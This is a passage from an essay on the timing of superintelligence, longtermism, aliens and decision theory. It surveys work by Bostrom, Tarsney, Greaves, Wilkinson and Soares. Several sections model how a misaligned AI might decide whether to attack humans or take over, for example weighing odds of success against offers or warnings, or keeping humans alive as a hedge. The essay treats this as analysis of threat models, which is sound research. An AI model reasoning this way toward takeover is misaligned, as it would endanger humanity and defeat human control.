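As a policy for AI, this would support any pause that made superintelligence even slightly safer, as long as the pause ended. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but has some chance, *q*, of becoming a permanent ban, which we count as a total loss. Building without a pause has an 80% chance of success, and pausing has a 90% × (1 − *q*) chance. The pause is worthwhile if *q* is below about 11%, and it hardly matters whether it lasts five years or fifty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario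 Amodei (2026), wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model in their own AI research. Such a wait is negligible on this scale, since 90 days would lose about 5 parts in 100 billion of the reachable universe.

### What is best for people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is about what would be best for people who already exist, leaving aside future generations, aliens and simulations. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

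In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out to about 1,400 more years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone instead, launching it now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

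The 97% is the point at which launching now is no better than never launching. It isn't a level of risk worth accepting if waiting would make the launch safer, so Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year. Waiting then stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

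| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and so does very fast progress because the work is soon done. Time preference can greatly change the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who discount the future at 3% a year should wait 29 years, because they give less weight to the centuries of life they might gain. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, they should launch at once.

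Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's advice, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop such a system quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

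We can put the cosmic view into the same model by replacing the death rate with *h*, the share of the future's value that each year of waiting puts at risk. It is best to launch when the risk of launching falls to h / (h + k). The table assumes that this risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful superintelligence would end the danger from other catastrophes.

| What a year's delay puts at risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
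|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people | 19% | 9 years |
| The cosmic future, with a 1% yearly chance of another catastrophe | 9% | 17 years |
| The cosmic future, with a 0.1% yearly chance | 0.9% | 38 years |
| The cosmic future, with no other danger | 2 in a billion | 184 years |

Someone who cares about the next billion years therefore wouldn't wait forever, and might wait only about twice as long as someone who cares about people alive today. The difference depends mostly on how dangerous the world would be in the meantime. The last row also assumes that safety research keeps improving at the same rate for nearly two centuries, which is optimistic.

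Even on Bostrom's terms, people would disagree about when to launch. Those who are old or ill gain most from an early launch, while a healthy teenager has time to wait for better odds. The calculation also leaves out much of what existing people want, such as for the world to outlast them and for their descendants to live in it. A person could reasonably refuse a longer life if it came with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom calls the paper an analysis of one perspective and says a decision about timing would have to consider other important factors.

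A treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would bring the two views closer together, because people who expected to live for centuries would have less reason to risk building superintelligence this decade. If the death rate had already fallen to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause in the scenario with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

Bostrom's practical objections to pauses apply on either view. A pause might come too early to help and make people unwilling to pause again, or move the work to military programmes and less careful countries. If computers and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained new models, progress could be dangerously abrupt when the pause ended. As in his work on the cosmic host, Bostrom is least worried about a short voluntary pause by a leading developer.

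### If someone else would settle the space

The argument that extinction loses nearly everything assumes that the universe would otherwise stay empty. But if humanity died out, other civilisations might take over much of the space it would have settled, and Finnveden's rounded estimate of their share is 70%. Let a region be worth 1 in human hands, *a* in the hands of aliens, *m* in the hands of a misaligned AI, and 0 if it stays empty. Extinction then loses

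1 − 0.7a

of the value of that space, while a misaligned AI that expands and keeps everyone else out loses 1 − m. The table assumes that the AI's goal is worthless, so that *m* is 0.

| Value of what aliens would do with the space | Loss if humanity dies out | Loss if a misaligned AI expands |
|---|---|---|
| As good as what we would do | 30% | 100% |
| Half as good | 65% | 100% |
| A hundredth as good | 99% | 100% |
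| As bad as ours would be good | 170% | 100% |

A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance* suggests using Finnveden's figures to compare human settlement, extinction and a misaligned AI in this way, assuming that whoever reaches a region first can keep it. If aliens are as good as we are, preventing such an AI from expanding is more than three times as important as preventing a pandemic that kills everyone. The table leaves out the young civilisations that the AI might also destroy in its path. If aliens would make the universe worse than empty, extinction is the greater loss, because even a worthless AI would keep them out.

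*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* assumes we have no reason to think a civilisation descended from humans would be better or worse than others. Efforts to prevent nuclear war and pandemics would then matter much less for the distant future, although they would still save people alive today. Work on AI would shift towards ensuring that whatever spreads from Earth has good values. One suggestion is to give AIs a desire not to settle space, which developers could remove once they knew the AI would accept correction. This could limit the damage from a failure, but developers who could reliably instil that desire might also be able to instil better goals.

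Nate Soares, working with Rob Bensinger, reaches a very different estimate of *a*. Soares thinks a universe used by a typical alien civilisation would be far better than an empty one, but far worse than one used by humans, even humans who never built superintelligence. He thinks a misaligned AI would do much worse than the aliens. If most of the value is lost in going from humans to aliens, and most of the rest in going from aliens to misaligned AI, *a* is small and extinction remains almost as bad as it would be in an empty universe.

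Soares's main reason is that human concern for outsiders may be an accident of our evolution. Our ancestors depended on people beyond their families and weren't clever enough to work out exactly when kindness would benefit them. A species with another history might never have come to care about strangers. Soares also doubts that most advanced species are conscious. He puts the odds that many of them are at one to two or one to three, assuming his picture of consciousness is roughly right. He guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If those AIs took a third of the space that others settle and made nothing of value, human extinction would lose 53% of the value even if the surviving aliens were as good as we are.

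Soares stresses that these are quick guesses. They rest on one example of an intelligent species, and Soares accepts that this species shows sadism as well as kindness.

One argument for rating aliens more highly considers two cases. If there are moral truths, aliens are as likely to discover them as we are. If there are none, we have little reason to prefer our own descendants, who will probably not share our values after a billion years either. The first case holds only if aliens also act on the truths they discover. The second is weaker than it looks, because an AI could preserve a goal for a very long time, and descendants who start from our values might stay closer to them than aliens who never held them.

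Soares's estimates don't support permanently giving up superintelligence. If humans somehow never built one, he estimates a 50% chance that humanity would eventually lose control of its region of space to evolved aliens and a 30% chance that it would lose control to misaligned AIs that aliens had built, which leaves a 20% chance of keeping control.

### Surviving and doing well

Even in an empty universe, humanity might survive and still achieve only a small part of what is possible. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025, partly with co-authors) argues that people who care about the long term have focused on survival and neglected how good the future would be if we survive.

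Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10%. Raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, and raising it to 100% would bring the expected value to 80%.

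If aliens would fill 70% of the space after our extinction and do as well there as we would, eliminating extinction risk would add only 0.6 percentage points instead of 2. The gain from improving the quality of human civilisation would stay the same. Believing in such aliens therefore strengthens MacAskill's case.

MacAskill defends the low estimate of 10% in the example by arguing that even a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could be making a moral mistake as serious as slavery without noticing. It might, for example, mistreat digital minds or fill galaxies with lives much less worthwhile than they could be. Value may also be the product of several factors, so that a serious failure in one greatly reduces the total. If there are five factors and a civilisation gets each 70% right, it achieves only 17% of the possible value.

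How much this matters depends on the moral view. If value keeps rising in proportion to the resources devoted to the best possible use, a civilisation that uses its galaxies for something slightly different may lose most of the value it could have had. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, many different civilisations might come close to it. But even then, coming close could be hard if one terrible practice in a distant galaxy is a serious flaw in the whole.

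MacAskill considers whether people would reach a very good future by coming to agree on what is good, or by trading with each other. Trade could work well if their goals call for different resources. For example, someone who wants to protect Earth's wilderness and someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds can both get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well if some groups can gain by threatening to do what others hate.

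One advantage of survival as a goal is that people with almost any values can support it. Any attempt to improve the future depends on somebody's idea of improvement, and acting confidently on a mistaken idea could do lasting harm. This is a reason to work on institutions that can recognise and correct moral errors, and to be wary of anyone who already has a detailed plan for the cosmic future.

### Choices that can be undone

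The longer a decision will last, the more it matters that later generations can correct it. Suppose people today have a 30% chance of choosing the right way to use the reachable universe, and would have a 60% chance after another thousand years of thought. Waiting would double the expected value and lose only about two in every 10 million reachable galaxies. An irreversible choice made now would therefore be hard to justify.

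Soares proposes something similar for AI. Developers would first use an AI for one limited task, which is to stop others from building dangerous AIs. They would then take as long as they needed to work out how to make an AI pursue everything humans want. He hopes that our values will mature and doesn't want to lock in what people happen to believe today. But whoever carried out the first task would have enormous power and might keep it.

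Leaving every choice open also has a drawback, because later generations can undo good decisions as well as bad ones. If a good constitution had a 1% chance of being overthrown each century, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The best approach may therefore be to keep the important choices open for a long time but make a few protections permanent from the start, such as a rule that nobody can abolish elections.

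Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that preparing for advanced AI involves more than alignment, because rapid progress would bring many other changes in quick succession. Existing space law, for example, may not be enough. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it sets no limit on how much material anyone may remove from them. Since 2015 the United States has allowed companies to own the resources they extract, and Luxembourg has done the same since 2017.

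That gap has mattered little so far because mining in space is difficult. It would matter much more if machines could copy themselves. If a company's output in space doubled every year, a five-year lead over a competitor growing at the same rate would make it 32 times as large. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, a rival that started a few years late might find nothing left. The winner could then control the energy needed to send probes to other galaxies.

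Countries may find it easier to agree on how to divide space before anyone knows who will be ahead. If two countries each have a 50% chance of taking everything, and each would be nearly as happy with half the galaxies as with all of them, both should prefer a treaty that guarantees each of them half. A country with a clear lead would have much less reason to sign. The treaty could also forbid launches to other stars without international approval and let early claims within the Solar System expire after a few decades.

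The ban on launches would be hardest to enforce for the nearest stars. By Sandberg's formula for overtaking probes, if an illegal probe left for a star 4.2 light years away at 99% of the speed of light, pursuers travelling at almost the speed of light would have to leave within about 15 days to arrive first. If the probe were going to the Andromeda galaxy, they could leave up to about 25,000 years later. Treaty members would therefore have to prevent unauthorised launches to nearby stars, but would have much longer to overtake a probe sent to a distant galaxy.

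### Warning aliens or asking them for help

A few people have suggested that humanity should broadcast a warning to aliens while it still controls its transmitters. The message would say that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and that aliens should never run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth. It would also ask them to treat any AI from Earth according to how it had treated its creators.

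Supporters hope that the message would influence the AI even if no alien ever received it. An AI that expected aliens to have been warned about it would have less to gain by taking over and more reason to keep humans alive. One version of the plan would send the message to star clusters in the Andromeda galaxy. The AI would have to wait 5 million years for a reply, so it couldn't quickly conclude that nobody had heard.

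The warning would probably have a tiny effect on the AI's decision. An AI that would attack at any chance of success above one in a billion, and that expected the warning to reduce its gains by a tenth, would still attack at any chance above about one in 900 million. It could also work out without a broadcast that aliens might judge its behaviour. Aliens who received a warning from Earth and then a friendly message a few years later would have no easy way to tell which sender to believe, and might distrust an AI that really was friendly.

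Critics add that a signal strong enough to be noticed in another galaxy would take enormous energy, and that the project could make AI safety look ridiculous. Some people worry more that it would reveal our location to hostile civilisations. Supporters answer that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any civilisation able to harm us probably knows about the planet already. That seems a fair reply about life on Earth, but a distant observer couldn't learn from signs of life that anyone here was about to build a rival.

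Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposes listening for advice from extraterrestrials instead. Borisenko argues that peaceful civilisations would outcompete aggressive ones by defending each other, and would by now have spread through the galaxy until further expansion stopped being worthwhile. If so, a peaceful civilisation would almost certainly exist within 100 light years of us, among about 1,000 candidate stars. To save energy, it might aim a laser at us for about 24 hours once a decade, and then send a message on how young civilisations usually fail.

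Existing searches could easily have missed such a signal. A telescope that watched one star for a single night would have less than a one-in-3,000 chance of catching it. If ten of the 1,000 stars had such a beacon, astronomers who watched all of them continuously could expect to see about one flash a year. Astronomers can therefore test the idea, and listening is less risky than broadcasting.

The claim that such neighbours almost certainly exist is much harder to accept. It requires life to be common, settlement to stop at just the right density, and nearly every civilisation to join the same peaceful network. The first condition alone is uncertain, since Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even before accounting for the lack of signals. Distance would also limit the help available. We would wait a century for a reply from a star 50 light years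 away, so only advice already on its way could help with an AI built in the next few decades.

A message might also be a trap, since a hostile AI could send instructions for building a copy of itself. Paul Christiano has argued that running an alien program could still make sense as a last resort. If we were sure that our own AI would destroy us, a hostile message could hardly make things worse, while a friendly one might save us. The argument depends on near certainty of disaster. If our own AI had a 50% chance of turning out well and the alien program had a 30% chance, running the program would lower our odds.

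## How far can reasoning about such distant futures be trusted?

Most arguments about the cosmic future multiply the enormous value of an outcome by a small change in its probability. This reasoning supports longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future, and explains why a patient AI might wait centuries before acting. But the calculation is useful only if we can tell whether an act raises or lowers that probability and how long the change will last.

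### Not knowing whether an act helps

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the journeys of other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child, who will live a different life and have different descendants. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero.

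Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, their effects cancel out in expectation, and helping her is still the better choice.

Decisions are harder when we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, a problem Greaves calls complex cluelessness. For example, giving out bednets saves children from malaria, but it also affects population size for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they are too different for us to assume they cancel out.

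Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good now and will eventually do either 1,000 units of further good or 1,000 units of harm. If the evidence supports any probability of the good result between 40% and 60%, the expected total could be anything from −199 to +201. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* replies that a rational person should settle on a precise probability. But the donation is worth +21 at 51% and −19 at 49%, so whether it seems worthwhile depends on a difference in probability that nobody could justify.

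Greaves also considers using the whole range of probabilities. One rule permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both donating and keeping the money. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative is better at any of those probabilities, so it forbids both. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

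Many proposals about the cosmic future look like complex cases, where the same action could help or do harm. A long ban on superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also become permanent. Broadcasting a warning to aliens might restrain a hostile AI, but it might also make the aliens distrust a friendly one.

### How long an effect lasts

Even an act that clearly helps may not help for long. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* assumes a fixed chance *r* each year that something wipes out the act's effect. The effect then lasts 1/*r* years on average, so a yearly chance of 0.1% gives about 1,000 years. If the act prevented human extinction, a later catastrophe could wipe out its effect, as could the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken our place had we gone extinct.

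Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction over the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time in that period on reducing the risk, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. The money buys about 2 trillionths of that working time, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic but uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

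The expected value of the second grant is

p × ∫ (v_e + v_s n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, v_e is the value produced on Earth each year, v_s is the value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. Tarsney assumes that settlement begins in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and supports 300 million people per star.

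The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Dividing r by ten therefore multiplies the grant's value by about 10,000 over much of the range. The table gives this value as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Yearly chance of losing the effect | Average duration | Value if humans settle space | Value if humans stay on Earth |
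|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, reducing extinction risk is the better choice if its effect lasts more than about 7,400 years on average. If humans stay on Earth, the effect has to last about 83 million years.

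Most of an action's expected value can lie in the far future even if little of it lies on cosmic timescales. At *r* = 1 in 100,000, 99% of the grant's value arrives within about a million years. An AI that expected its effects to last 100,000 years on average would give a galaxy it could reach in 3 million years only about a ten-trillionth of its full weight, even if it had no time preference. Tarsney tentatively concludes that we should plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

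### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad, the critic of Turner's results on power, has also argued that estimates of the astronomical value of reducing risk neglect later risks. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out each century, it can expect to survive 0.8/0.2 = 4 more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to 5. If the risk is 1% per century, removing it for this century raises the expected survival time from 99 centuries to 100. Whatever the level of risk, eliminating it for this century adds only one expected century if the risk in later centuries stays the same.

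The astronomical estimates therefore depend on the idea of a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. Tarsney considers this idea plausible but highly speculative, and cites Thorstad's case against it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but might do little against engineered diseases or a hostile AI. Many of the dangers that most worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may bring others.

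The best reply is that we can't be sure the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. If it does, removing a 20% risk this century gains 200,000 centuries. Multiplying that by the 1-in-1,000 chance gives an expected gain of 200 centuries, compared with one century if the risk never falls.

Tarsney uses the same reasoning about *r*. A 1-in-1,000 chance that humans will settle space, combined with a 1-in-1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million, makes the extinction grant 47 times as valuable as the health grant. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will run 10^25 happy simulated lives around each star raises that to about 160 billion times.

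But almost all of that last figure comes from assumptions whose combined probability is one in a trillion. Even if they are all true, the grant has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making the difference. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the probability of the simulated lives might be as low as 10^−1000, which would bring the grant's advantage back down to about 47 times. Tarsney thinks that would be overconfident but accepts that such judgements are partly subjective.

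### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a hypothetical donor with $2,000, choosing between two charities. The first will certainly use the money to save a child from malaria. The second studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future, and the donation has a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value, even if the first charity could save a billion children.

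Fanaticism is the view that, however small the chance of winning a gamble, some finite reward is large enough to make the gamble better than a modest certain good. A fanatical paperclip maximiser that already controlled a galaxy would stake all of it on a strange physical theory if the gamble would produce enough paperclips were the theory true.

Many people find this absurd, but Wilkinson points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance.

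Wilkinson's more direct defence uses a series of gambles. The first step takes a certain good, reduces its probability by 1% and makes the reward ten times larger. This seems to be an improvement, and so does each repetition. After 10,000 steps, the chance of winning is about 2 in 10^44. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always produces something better, the last gamble is better than the certain good. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that at some step a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the reward.

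A bounded utility function is a common way out. Suppose an AI values *V* stars at

V / (V + 1 million)

which can never exceed 1. A million stars are worth 0.5 to it, and even the whole Virgo Supercluster is worth just under 1. It would therefore refuse to give up a certain million stars for a gamble on the supercluster unless its chance of winning was above about 50%. This makes its goal resource-satiable, since a single galaxy of 100 billion stars would give it 99.999% of what it could ever have.

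The drawback is that the AI's choices now depend on things it can't affect. Suppose it learns that a billion other stars already serve its goal in places it will never reach. Another million stars would add very little, and it would accept the same gamble at odds of about 1 in 1,000. Wilkinson objects that avoiding fanaticism can make a moral choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds this argument instructive but not persuasive.

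Bounded utility also gives less protection in realistic cases. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that people rarely choose between a certain good and a nearly hopeless gamble. More often, a very good and a very bad outcome are both already quite likely, and people can only shift the odds slightly. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of getting the supercluster and otherwise gets nothing. Even with the bounded function, it would give up a guaranteed extra star for any improvement in its odds greater than one in 2 million. Tarsney suggests that an agent may reasonably have no preference in such cases, rather than having to be fanatical or anti-fanatical.

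### When most minds like ours are simulated

Robin Hanson has proposed a different answer to claims of enormous influence. In a world with a huge number of people, very few can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so the more people we think depend on us, the less likely it should seem that we have that power.

Brian Tomasik develops a version of this idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). If civilisations that spread through space run many simulations of planets like ours, most minds like ours are in simulations that end before anyone settles space. Those minds can help the people around them but have no distant future to influence.

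Let *N* be the amount of experience in the far future and *E* the amount on Earth in the next century or two. Let *F* be the share of the far future's experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to settle space. Tomasik estimates that the ratio between the value of acting for the far future and acting for the near future is

T × D / (E/N + F)

where *T* reflects how much more a unit of future experience matters and *D* how much harder it is to influence. Suppose *N* is 10^30 times *E*. With *T* at 10,000 and *D* at 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be 10^31 if nobody ran such simulations. If one part in a million of the far future's experience is in them, there are 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one, and the ratio falls to 10 million.

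Under these assumptions, making the future larger doesn't strengthen the case for focusing on it. A larger future gives a real Earth more to influence but also adds simulated Earths in the same proportion. Acting for the far future is still 10 million times as valuable as acting for the near future, but different guesses could reverse that. If *F* were 10% and *D* one in a million, acting for the near future would be ten times as valuable.

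One objection is that such simulations may not exist. If we give that a 1% chance, the far future is worth at least 10^29 times as much as the near future to someone who treats herself as a single person, real or simulated, because the 1% chance outweighs everything else. Tomasik replies that we should choose for all our copies together. If the simulated copies exist, they are so numerous that their good deeds add up to an astronomical amount, and the ratio stays near 10 million. The size of the discount therefore depends partly on decision theory.

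How the possibility of being in a simulation affects an agent's behaviour also depends on what the agent values. A paperclip maximiser that didn't count simulated paperclips would gain nothing from short-term work in a simulation, so it would act as though it were in the real world unless it expected the simulators to reward it.

### If the universe is infinite

Bostrom expected a cosmic host partly because space may be infinite and contain infinitely many civilisations. The total number of paperclips would then probably be infinite whatever the AI did. Adding a trillion paperclips would not change an infinite total, so an AI that compared totals would have no reason to make any.

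Expected value calculations also fail when rewards are infinite. A 50% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, and so does a 1 in 10^100 chance, so we can't use expected value to choose between them. If the universe contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, the total may have no definite value, because it depends on the order in which we add things up.

An AI could instead count only the difference it makes. This works for a causal reasoner that can affect only the finite reachable universe. A functional reasoner that chooses for infinitely many copies of itself still makes an infinite difference, so it would need another way to compare its options.

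### Which doubts would a superintelligence share?

Much of our cluelessness comes from limited knowledge. Tarsney imagines someone with ordinary human powers who knows the objective probability of every result of every act. This person could write a book explaining how to improve the far future, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade the right people to follow it. A superintelligence would know less than that, but it could probably forecast how bednets affect population far better than we can. Whether a larger population is good would still depend partly on values.

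Chaos would limit even very good forecasts. As *On Consequentialism and Fairness* points out, even if we knew exactly how causes work, our measurements of the present would still contain errors. If an error in some system doubles every day, measuring a billion times more precisely extends a forecast by only 30 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^110 times more precise.

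An AI could often avoid this problem by controlling things instead of predicting them. For example, it could keep a computer running underground without forecasting next century's weather. By storing copies of its goals and correcting errors, it could also make *r* much smaller for its own plans than it is for the plans of a human charity. It would have less control over *r* when its plans involved other civilisations.

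However intelligent an AI is, the speed of light prevents it from learning about distant civilisations in time. A probe sent to a galaxy a billion light years away can't report back until at least 2 billion years after it leaves.

More data also wouldn't necessarily tell an AI how to reason from its own existence. In the rebuilt model of grabby aliens, we are either probably alone in the observable universe or almost certainly not, depending on the anthropic assumption. Two superintelligences with the same observations could disagree by that much. They could also disagree about fanaticism or infinite totals, because these depend on how an agent values outcomes and chooses between gambles. Training might accidentally fix an AI's answers to such questions well before it is able to think about them.

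### Waiting, hedging or ignoring the far future

An AI should wait before carrying out an irreversible plan if it expects to learn something useful. Suppose the plan has a 52% chance of gaining a certain amount and a 48% chance of losing the same amount. Acting now has an expected gain of 4% of that amount. If a century of study would let the AI judge correctly 90% of the time whether the plan was good or bad, and it could drop the plan if it looked bad, the expected gain would rise to 42%. A patient AI would lose only a negligible share of the reachable universe by waiting that long. If chaos prevented it from ever learning more, waiting would gain it nothing.

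Waiting also has risks. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* points out that the chance of a large mistake grows over time, and that someone who keeps accumulating resources may become a target. An AI that humans could still switch off would have to weigh these risks against what it might learn by waiting.

If more study is unlikely to settle the question, the AI might hedge. Greaves describes donors who give something in case it does a great deal of good, but give far less than they would if they were confident. An AI could send probes to some galaxies and leave others alone, or keep humans alive because it couldn't fully undo the decision to kill them. But an AI that simply maximises expected value has no reason to divide its resources like this unless the returns diminish or it wants to keep its options open.

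An AI might also ignore the far future, either because it expects its effects to disappear quickly or because it disregards very small chances. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over, and humans offer it a billionth of everything it could win. A fanatical AI with a resource-hungry goal would attack, but one that ignored any chance below one in 100,000 would accept the offer.

This protection would weaken as the AI became more powerful. For Tarsney's donor, *p* is 2 in 100 trillion, and the whole case for the far future rests on tiny probabilities. For an AI that already controlled the Solar System, the chance of affecting other galaxies might be close to 1, so a rule against acting on tiny chances would no longer apply.
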